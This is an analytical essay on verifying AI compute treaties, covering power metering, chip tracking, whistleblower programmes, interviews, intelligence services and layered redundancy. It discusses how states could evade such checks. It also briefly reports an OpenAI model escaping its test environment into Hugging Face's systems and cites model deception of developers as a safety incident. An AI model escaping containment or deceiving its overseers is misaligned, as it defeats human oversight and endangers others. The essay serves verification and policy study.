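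Training is also difficult to verify because chips often repeat a calculation when this is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Suppose the chips in the illustration ran at 50 per cent of their peak, but a fifth of their operations were repeats, so useful work was 40 per cent of the peak. The declared run accounts for 80 per cent of the operations if the Verifier allows for the repeats, but 64 per cent if it doesn't. Not knowing how many operations were repeats therefore leaves the Verifier uncertain about efficiency again. Finished models normally don't repeat calculations in this way, so the method suits them better. The Verifier could forbid repeats in training, but this would make training much less efficient.

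The same power reading can also fit several jobs with different numbers of operations. For each server, a Prover could report the job with the fewest operations and hide other work in the difference. Baker and colleagues would accept a set of explanations only if the jobs described, taken together, made nearly the most efficient use of the machines.

The third method checks how power use changes over time. A training run may raise and lower power use in a recognisable pattern, which the Verifier could learn by running the declared job on similar chips in a trusted cluster. The check could also support the assumption about efficiency, because a new technique that speeds up a job may change the pattern. But nobody has ruled out that a Prover could produce the same pattern with fewer chip-hours and use the rest for something else. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to identify work from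 power use when the opponent is a state. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the Verifier could then collect power readings from jobs it had already identified.

With any of these methods, a developer gains by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needed. It might declare the same job twice or add pointless calculations. The Verifier can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect pointless calculations in complicated code to be the hardest to detect.

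A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the Verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip avoids this, but may require engineers to redesign the servers and install thousands of small devices. Putting a meter on each server is a compromise. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and generators.

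Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder solution for agreements that limit only training. The Verifier could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between each group and the outside. The connection would be fast enough for a finished model to send out text, but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The Verifier wouldn't have to see the code or interpret power readings. In the running example, though, this wouldn't stop the developer from serving a dangerous model it had already trained.

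### Tracking chips from the factory

The Verifier can attach meters only at sites it knows about. To rule out secret clusters, it relies on the *chain of custody*, a record of each chip's location and owner, which inspectors check by random sampling. Scher and Thiergart would start this record by having inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and set up cameras to check that none leave.

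The sample doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose the record lists 4 million chips, and one in a thousand of them, or 4,000, are not where they should be. That is enough for a large secret cluster, and the same 3,000 random checks that would expose false traffic records would probably find at least one missing chip. If the record lists 20 million chips, the same 4,000 are only one in 5,000, and the Verifier needs about 15,000 checks. If a chip is missing, the Verifier would then need to investigate why, since it might have broken. The Verifier also has to confirm that chips reported as scrapped were destroyed, because otherwise a Prover could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

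Random checks can't find a chip that was never on the list. The Verifier can list new chips at the factories, which are few and hard to hide. Chips already in use are harder to list. In 2023 Shavit warned that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, and that governments might be unable to find some. There are now millions. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to confirm the location and owner of many existing chips, but nobody knows how many would remain missing.

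Even a small share could matter. If 5,000 chips like those in the illustration were missing, their owner could run them for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 per cent of the declared training run. Shavit points out that untracked chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that a Verifier can reliably detect. Old chips should matter less as they wear out and newer ones become much faster, though better algorithms would let owners do more with the old ones.

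Export controls may help by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate to find them. Chips that have already been smuggled would still be hard to trace, and every year without a list of existing chips adds more that inspectors would have to find later. Scher and Thiergart therefore include tracking existing chips among the work that has to start early.

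## Personnel-based verification: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

Inspectors who check a random sample of listed AI chips can't find an unlisted one. But people bought that chip, installed it and keep it running, and personnel-based verification tries to learn what those people know. Staff may report a violation deliberately or give it away in an interview, or a foreign intelligence service may obtain the information from them. Any of these methods could expose all four kinds of cheating, and none depends on new hardware.

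### How many people would know

All of these methods rest on the assumption that large groups rarely keep a secret. To show how large the groups are, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models.

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

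The developers defined contributors differently, so the counts don't show that Gemini needed four times as many people as GPT-4. The counts also leave out many potential witnesses. OpenAI's list apparently doesn't name the Microsoft staff who supported its training infrastructure. All three lists probably omit suppliers' employees, product staff, and the people who build and maintain data centres.

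However, people who work on a model do not necessarily know about a violation. Someone who cleaned the training data may not know which model the company's servers are running a year later.

Suppose *n* people know about a violation and each has the same chance, *p*, of revealing it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 287 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. If only 20 people know, that falls to 18 per cent. If 287 people know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 25 per cent. The size of the workforce therefore matters less than how many people know enough to report something and how willing they are to do so. Baker and colleagues give no estimate of either, and they call the reliability of personnel-based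 methods unclear.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is least likely in a state that punishes disloyalty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. This fits the premise that somebody will eventually talk, but it took about fifteen years, and an AI agreement would need a warning within months.

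Some violations need more accomplices than others. The table below condenses a longer list by Baker and colleagues. In every case, the officials who order the violation would also know about it, as would anyone who helps defeat the Verifier's equipment.

| Violation | Others who would know |
|---|---|
| False declaration, or forbidden work in a declared project | Researchers and engineers on that project |
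| Secret work in a known data centre | Engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work altered to hide it; staff who manage the computers |
| Secret data centre | The engineers; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance, procurement and legal staff |

In the running example, a developer that builds a secret data centre for its dangerous model has to involve electricians, guards and accountants. One that runs the same model in a declared data centre, and reports it as the old, harmless one, may need to involve only some engineers and a few managers. Personnel-based methods are therefore most useful for the subgoal of no hidden clusters, where satellite images and chip records have their largest gaps.

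### Giving staff a safe way to report

A formal whistleblower programme has an advantage over spying because a Prover may accept it as legitimate. The Prover might then agree to let its employees talk privately with the Verifier. But a Prover that is cheating will want to stop those conversations, or at least find out who took part.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't help an employee who works under a camera or whose computer already contains spyware. Baker and colleagues would instead have employees visit a building that the Verifier has secured, perhaps a small office near the Prover's own.

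The agreement would require the Prover to send many relevant employees to the reporting site at regular intervals, whether or not they had anything to say. If only people with something to report went, the Prover could identify them by watching who visited. Every visit would last the same time, so that a longer stay wouldn't reveal a whistleblower. If 400 engineers each visited twice a year, the Prover would see 800 visits of equal length and couldn't tell which of them produced a report.

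The report's contents may still identify the whistleblower. If inspectors turn up at a secret building that only 12 people knew about, the Prover has 12 suspects, no matter how many employees visited the office. To protect the source, the Verifier could delay the inspection or inspect several other sites at the same time, but a delay lets the violation continue.

A large supplier can't send all its staff to interviews. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. The Verifier would have to concentrate on the most relevant people, so it would miss some witnesses. People whom the Prover doesn't watch closely, such as a supplier's staff, could still report violations through anonymous internet services.

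A Prover could also send the wrong people, such as engineers who know nothing, or actors. The Verifier can check the visitors against publication records and social media, ask them questions that someone in their claimed job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of people in each role is plausible. The deception also adds accomplices, and each impostor who visits the office has a chance to report it.

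### Showing employees the declaration

An employee may have evidence of a violation without realising it. For example, an engineer who keeps a dangerous model running may assume that it passed its weapons test and that the company declared it. The engineer will not know there is anything to report until someone shows them the declaration, which says that the servers are running a different model.

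The declaration is full of secrets, so the Verifier's staff can't simply hand it over and read along. Baker and colleagues propose a low-tech solution:

1. The Prover loads the relevant claims onto a personal computer, for example its training code and a record of which projects used which chips.
2. The Verifier takes a hash of the files. This lets it confirm that the Prover has made the same claims elsewhere.
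3. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work.
4. One representative from each side stays in the room, where neither can see the screen or the keyboard.

The Verifier knows the employee has read the real declaration, and the Prover knows the Verifier has not. The Prover's representative also can't see which page the employee is looking at, which makes intimidation harder. Model weights are usually too large for a personal computer, so this method suits code and plans better than models.

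The Verifier could instead ask the employee for facts that should match the declaration. The Verifier then doesn't have to show the employee anything, but the employee has to disclose more.

The two sides would agree in advance on what a whistleblower may reveal. Whistleblowers would be allowed to describe the suspected violation at a high level, with enough information for inspectors to investigate, but not to copy models, data or code, except through a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides could also agree on which questions the Verifier may ask employees. If the Verifier's staff pressed for trade secrets, the employees could tell their employer, which would let the Prover check the Verifier as well.

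Because of these limits, a report will rarely prove a violation. The Verifier can use it to decide where to look, but then needs to confirm the report another way, such as through an inspection or a check on a trusted cluster.

### Rewards and asylum

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known reward scheme. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle, and the three shared $83 million, or 20 per cent of that.

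The SEC awarded nearly $600 million to 68 whistleblowers in the 2023 financial year, according to its annual report. Nobody can receive more than 30 per cent of the penalties, so their information must have led to at least about $2 billion in penalties. The SEC also received more than 18,000 tips that year. Most of the awards were probably for older tips, so the two figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that a Verifier who offers large rewards should expect to read many reports that lead nowhere.

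Rewards may also tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the Verifier can confirm the allegation independently. This protects the Prover against false accusations, but a truthful whistleblower may go unpaid if the Prover hid the evidence well.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers out of the fines its cases produce. A treaty body might not be able to do this, because a state that breaks an AI agreement may never pay anything, so the parties would need to set up a reward fund beforehand.

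The possible incentives listed by Baker and colleagues also include asylum or refugee status, training, hiring practices and public statements by leaders that reporting is legitimate. Asylum is probably the most important of these for employees of a government that is itself cheating, since money is little use to someone in prison. The asylum would have to cover their families too. Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these incentives would necessarily overcome a serious effort by a major state to divide up the work and ensure loyalty.

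### What the law protected in late 2026

AI companies have already discouraged staff from speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

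Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain why existing US law gave these employees little help in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Most protection for private-sector workers covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

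The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers security failures that could let a foreign party steal AI technology. An employee could take the warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, the employee could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill.

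Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 November 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence act. The bill offers no financial rewards like those the SEC pays whistleblowers.

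California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts or company rules to stop certain employees from reporting dangers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising the need for a secure reporting channel and requiring companies to post workplace notices of employees' rights.

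SB 53's main weakness is its narrow coverage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law's ban on contracts that prevent whistleblowing applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers would probably not be covered, but might be the one who knows which model is running. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

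SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that such a statement breaks California law, so the state's ordinary whistleblower protections apply to any employee who reports it. If an AI agreement became part of domestic law, legislators could treat false declarations in the same way, without having to decide in advance which employees were likely to notice them.

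New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, which would also have required safety plans and incident reports.

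European Union law covers more people, because the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

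These laws protect people against their employers, so they help when a company cheats without its government's knowledge but do much less when the government is part of the violation. The American bill would protect an engineer who reported a violation to the Justice Department, but the same engineer might be prosecuted for espionage for giving that information to a Chinese inspector. A treaty would therefore need to require each party to make it legal, under its own law, to report violations to the foreign Verifier within the agreed limits. A government determined to cheat could still ignore that rule, so the unidentifiable visits and the offer of asylum matter more than any right to sue.

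### Interviews and what contradictions can show

A whistleblower intends to reveal a violation, while an interviewee may do so by accident. The Verifier can therefore learn from interviewing even people who are loyal to the Prover, unless they are very good liars.

Suppose the Verifier interviews five engineers separately about the model the developer declared. It might ask when they last updated it, how many chips it used in March, and who was on call when it failed. Honest engineers will forget details and disagree about some of them. Engineers describing a model that nobody used have to invent the details, and these may contradict one another, the declaration, or the power readings.

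Provers can prepare for interviews by rehearsing a common story, keeping the least convincing employees away, and having the others claim not to remember. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow, agreed range of questions to protect trade secrets, but this also makes rehearsal easier, since the Prover knows roughly what the Verifier will ask. Agreeing only on the range of topics and leaving the exact questions open would make rehearsal harder.

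Weapons inspections in Iraq show that inspectors learn more from officials when they have other evidence to check the answers against. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors for four years that Iraq had never run an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors then found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that, and the officials had no credible explanation for the rest. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected the following month.

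The later inspections relied more on getting people to talk freely. In March 2003, however, chief inspector Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that only 10 of the 38 people his team had asked for private interviews had accepted on its terms. Others wanted an Iraqi official in the room or a recording of the conversation. Blix still considered interviews useful, but said it was difficult to protect interviewees from undue influence inside Iraq.

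Those refusals were poor evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, because frightened people may refuse to speak privately whether or not there is anything to hide. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. The growth medium was much better evidence of a violation, because the inspectors could compare officials' statements with import records that the officials did not control. Chip makers' sales records could play the same role for AI agreements.

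A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more powerful. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility but decline to recommend developing one, because it could be abused. A government could use it against journalists or political opponents. A Prover could also use it to undermine verification, by asking every employee whether they had reported anything to the Verifier and by staffing its secret projects only with people who passed a loyalty test.

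### Intelligence services

Intelligence services don't need a rival state's permission to recruit agents, intercept messages or break into computers, so they can keep working when a Prover blocks interviews and stops sending employees to the Verifier's office. They can also work before any agreement exists.

Baker and colleagues would leave intelligence gathering to national services rather than an international agency. States have spent decades building these services, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Authorising an international agency to spy would also expose every member to a new risk, whereas national services already spy on one another.

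Countries without large intelligence services would have to rely on those of other countries. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third country might trust each to watch the other, because each would want to know if the other was cheating.

This argument gives more reason to expect that rivals will find violations than that they will report them honestly. A rival has an interest in discovering real violations, but it may also gain from alleging a false one, or keep quiet about a real one to protect an agent. The third country usually can't examine the evidence, because showing it could reveal how the intelligence service obtained it. Having rivals watch each other protects somewhat against silence but less against exaggeration, because each side can deny a true accusation as easily as a false one.

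The nuclear record includes both successes and failures. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said their intelligence services had followed the project for years. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only a few days before the announcement, and inspectors confirmed its existence when they visited the following month. The plant was not yet operating, so the warning came early enough to be useful.

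In October 2002, by contrast, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for rockets. IAEA inspectors investigated, and in March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that the programme had restarted. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

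The same services had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War, when they badly underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear work had advanced. Two well-known cases can't give a success rate, because sites that nobody has found don't appear in the record.

AI chips, like the aluminium tubes, have more than one possible use. An agent may see thousands of chips arrive at a warehouse without learning whether they will run a forbidden model, a permitted one, or weather forecasts. Fordow was easier to interpret, because a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain has few innocent explanations. In both nuclear cases, the dispute became much clearer once inspectors could visit the sites identified by intelligence. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors a similar right of access.

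*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't restrict exports to the company until November 2026. The case shows how close spies can get to the chip trade, but not that intelligence can locate the missing chips. It also suggests that a government may take a long time to act even on strong suspicions.

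### A small team under surveillance

The most obvious way to defeat all three methods is to tell very few people about the violation. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy measures and a smaller organisation as the ways to evade whistleblowers. A state could choose engineers it trusts, watch them and their families, and isolate them. It could also divide the work so that nobody saw enough to recognise a violation.

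Some of these measures look the same as good security. AI developers need to vet their staff and restrict access to model weights because foreign spies want to steal the weights. In September 2026 two US senators proposed a bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report how they vet staff and guard against insiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Such rules would leave fewer people able to witness a violation, but because they would also have a good purpose, a Verifier could not treat tight security as a sign of cheating.

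Larger violations are harder to keep secret, and the agreements discussed here concern thousands of chips running for months. A trusted team of 20 might write the code for a secret model, but it is unlikely to also build the data centre, supply the power and replace broken chips. Dividing the work keeps most of the people involved from understanding what they are part of, but the Verifier can partly overcome this by showing them the declaration. A technician can then notice that a building isn't on the list of data centres, even without knowing what the building is for.

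That reply is strongest for a secret data centre and much weaker for a false declaration. In the running example, the technicians see the declared number of chips working normally in the declared building. Only the people who loaded the model know that it is the wrong one. If there are 15 of them and the state has chosen them well, personnel-based methods may find nothing, and the Verifier then has to rely on re-running the answers or tapping the network.

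### When AI does the work

Automation could make the team smaller without any special effort at secrecy. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less certain than it looks.

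Neither figure measures the number of witnesses. A company whose AI writes most of the code may keep all its engineers and have them supervise more projects. OpenAI's measurements in September 2026 showed people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours. Someone who corrects an AI agent's work will usually know what the work is for. Still, the trend is clearly towards fewer witnesses. If the number of people who knew about a violation fell from 287 to 30, and each still had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94 to 26 per cent.

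Baker and colleagues reply that some people would remain even if AI could do all the engineering. Organisations would still have leaders, data centres would still need people to build and maintain them, and someone might have to oversee how the models are used, especially if the law required it. But most of these people know about buildings and machines. Detecting false declarations and forbidden work inside declared projects depends most on engineers as witnesses, and automation removes those witnesses. So personnel-based methods could remain fairly good at finding secret data centres while becoming much worse at checking the accuracy of declarations and the compliance of declared projects. Since a layer is supposed to cover all four subgoals, the three personnel-based layers might gradually become incomplete.

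Baker and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to replace some of the lost witnesses. An agreement could require developers to train every AI system that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Such a system might be a better witness than a person in some ways, because it could compare thousands of pages of records with the declaration and has no family the government could threaten.

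A Prover could remove an AI engineer's tendency to report violations, or never train it to report them. Baker and colleagues point out that whoever did this would become a possible whistleblower, but it might take only a handful of people, and the Prover could choose the most loyal ones available. The Prover also controls what the AI system sees and where its messages go, so it could show the system a false declaration or block its reports to the Verifier. Before treating a lack of reports as evidence of compliance, the Verifier would have to check that the Prover was really using the approved AI engineer and that its reports could get out. Those checks would again require technical methods.

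The AI system's reports might also be wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the critical safety incidents that SB 53 covers, including a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. A Verifier should be cautious about reports from a system that might do this. As with a human whistleblower's report, it could investigate and wait for independent confirmation before accusing anyone.

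A Verifier could at least monitor how quickly the number of potential human witnesses is falling. Lau and colleagues report that a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill in the US House of Representatives, would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An international agreement could require declarations to include how many people worked on each large project and what they did. If the number for a frontier model fell from several hundred to a few dozen, the Verifier would know to put less weight on the fact that nobody had reported anything.

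## The argument for running the families in parallel

A Verifier might use several methods at once to divide up the work, with one team looking for secret data centres while another re-runs samples of declared training. Baker and colleagues point out that working on several subgoals in parallel makes verification faster. But each kind of cheating is still covered by only one method, so if the re-runs have a flaw, false declarations will go unnoticed.

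*Redundancy* means that several methods check the same thing. A Verifier might re-run the declared work, read signed records from the chips that did it, and ask the engineers about it. A developer that declared an old, harmless model while serving a dangerous one to customers would then have to get past all three checks.

The IAEA combines accounts of declared nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors and cameras can provide redundancy by watching the same declared plant, while satellite images can also do a separate job by helping to find undeclared plants.

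The case for using the three families together is a case for redundancy. It rests on four claims:

- Each layer can check all four subgoals.
- The layers fail for different reasons.
- A violator has to escape all of them.
- The layers protect one another, because defeating one makes the violator easier to catch with another.

If two layers share a hidden weakness, combining them helps less, and sometimes not at all. Even if all the layers fail for different reasons, the other three claims could still be wrong.

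### How much of the job each family can do

The on-chip family has the clearest gap. Chips that lock without a licence can rule out hidden clusters only after the Verifier has used other methods, such as satellite images, to find both the older chips sold without locks and the factories that make AI chips.

Finding the factories is the easier part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

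The older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. The other 4.5 million belonged to owners in China, smaller companies elsewhere, and unidentified owners. A secret data centre with 1 per cent of those 4.5 million would have 45,000 chips without locks, far above the "thousands" that count as large-scale.

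A Verifier should do much better than this, because Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing chips when an agreement begins. If the Verifier tracks every new chip after that, it has to find the hidden existing chips only once. Locked chips would then cover more of the problem each year as the unlocked ones wore out, but they would add little at the start, when the Verifier knew least.

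The other two families also have gaps. The off-chip record misses chips that were never listed, and personnel-based methods may miss a false declaration that only a few people know about.

Some layers may also miss small violations. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records and network taps might be able to check even small-scale use of a frontier model. They doubt that power meters or personnel-based methods could, because a small job fits within a meter's margin of error and needs few people. A Verifier with all six layers might therefore have only two that can detect a small violation.

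It is too strong, at least for now, to claim that each layer can verify an agreement on its own. The argument for redundancy doesn't depend on that claim, because a layer that is poor at finding hidden clusters can still help to catch false declarations. The Verifier mainly needs several reasonable methods for whichever subgoal is least well covered.

That subgoal is likely to be finding hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this will be the first to become unmanageable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret site with 5,000 chips could therefore be large-scale yet too small for satellites to find reliably.

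### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose each family has some chance of detecting a particular violation. The violation stays secret only if every family misses it, so the Verifier multiplies the chances of missing it and subtracts the result from one:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − on-chip) × (1 − off-chip) × (1 − personnel)

The Verifier repeats this for each subgoal and takes the lowest result, because a determined violator will choose the weakest one. The figures below are invented and treat each family as a single layer.

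| Methods in use | Accuracy | Compliance | Full accounting | No hidden clusters | Weakest subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Off-chip only | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Personnel only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Best single family for each subgoal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three families | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

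The chance that all three families miss a false declaration is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.048, so the Verifier catches about 95 per cent of false declarations.

Choosing the best family for each subgoal gives the Verifier no more overall protection here than using the off-chip family alone. It makes lying about declared work riskier, so a violator will build a secret data centre instead and still have an even chance of escaping. Using all three families raises the chance of finding that data centre to 80 per cent, even though no single family finds it more than half the time.

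The Verifier could reach the same 0.80 more cheaply by using only on-chip records for accuracy and compliance (0.80 each), adding off-chip methods for full accounting (0.88), and using all three families only to look for hidden clusters (0.80). If the figures in the table were reliable, paying for anything more would waste money.

But the figures could be badly wrong. Suppose someone finds an unfixable flaw in the chips, and on-chip detection falls to zero for every subgoal. Under the cheaper plan, the developer could then lie about its work without any risk of detection, because nothing else checks accuracy. With all three families in full use, the overall figure would fall only from 0.80 to 0.75. If the off-chip or the personnel family failed completely instead, it would fall to 0.60.

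Redundancy is most valuable as protection against misjudging how well a method works. This risk is serious because most of these methods have never been tested against a state trying to defeat them.

A Verifier can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. Raising the on-chip figure for accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 would not change the overall result, but raising the personnel figure for hidden clusters from 0.50 to 0.70 would lift it from 0.80 to 0.88. A government might therefore get more from spending on a good whistleblower programme than on a slightly better chip.

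### When a violator really has to escape every family

The formula applies only if all three families monitor the same activity. Suppose new data centres rely on their chips' own records, while older ones, whose chips lack the right features, rely on taps and power meters. A developer can then run its secret job at an older site and face only one of the two technical families. Leaving personnel aside, its chance of being caught is 0.60, compared with 0.88 if both families covered that site.

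A Prover might also try to avoid the checks by refusing to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that refusal can itself count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make it a breach of the rules. A Prover that refused all inspectors would therefore no longer appear compliant, even if they never learned what it was hiding.

It also helps if the violator doesn't know every method it has to evade. The two sides have to publish the designs of some equipment so that both can trust it, but a violator can study a published design for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret. A developer might then learn how to fool the power meters without knowing what else the Verifier is measuring.

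Hiding from one method can also leave a violator more exposed to another, as in the earlier example of an underwater data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a state that puts the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Once the site is running, satellites are unlikely to detect its heat unless the water is shallow and calm. Underwater microphones would do only slightly better, and it could be hard to tell what was making the noise.

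Building the site would be much harder to hide. The chips have to sit in strong steel vessels, which take similar skills to make as full-sized submarines, and only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build those. The site also needs a power cable from the shore. Of the around 60 cable-laying ships in the world, perhaps 20 to 30 can install power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that reveal their position.

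An underwater cluster would also be hard to repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. With current designs, a sealed underwater unit has to be lifted out of the sea for repair. The state would need either an enormous number of spare parts already connected or regular visits by ship, which other countries could watch.

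Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could manage this, at great cost and with long delays. They think a violator would more likely build underground or disguise the data centre as another industrial site. A disguised building doesn't need a submarine yard or cable ship, so hiding from satellites this way exposes the violator much less.

### How tampering creates witnesses

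The formula treats each family's chance of success as fixed, but the claim that layers protect one another implies that trying to defeat one family can raise another's chance. For example, if a violator has to recruit people to defeat one family, the personnel-based family is more likely to succeed.

Suppose a state wants to alter an AI chip so that it leaves certain jobs out of its signed records. The state would need hardware security researchers to design a flaw that survives inspection, and then someone to get the altered design into production. Factories print circuits using a pattern called a mask, so the state would have to change or replace the mask.

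It is difficult to change an existing chip's mask secretly. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about such a change. Software blocks changes that lack the required approvals, and staff test finished chips for anomalies. The standard procedure also requires several levels of sign-off and leaves a paper trail.

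None of these people has to know about the dangerous model. An employee who sees that someone changed a mask without the usual approvals already has something to report.

The effect could be large. In the earlier example, 20 people who each had a 1 per cent chance of talking gave an 18 per cent chance of at least one report. If tampering with the chips involved another 30 such people, the chance would rise to about 40 per cent.

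Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading hardware security researchers and give each of them a chance to report a violation. One academic told them that the United States had perhaps a handful of groups that were very good at attacking hardware, and that they all knew one another. The same academic put the number of American hardware security researchers at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe had at least 200 serious ones.

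This protection is much weaker if the chip already has an accidental flaw. The violator then only has to find the flaw and keep it secret, which a few people in an intelligence service could do without changing the mask or deceiving the factory. Researchers have often broken security features in chips, so a violator would probably try this first. A state with close control over a chip factory could also order staff to skip the usual approvals, though the people who carried out the order would still know.

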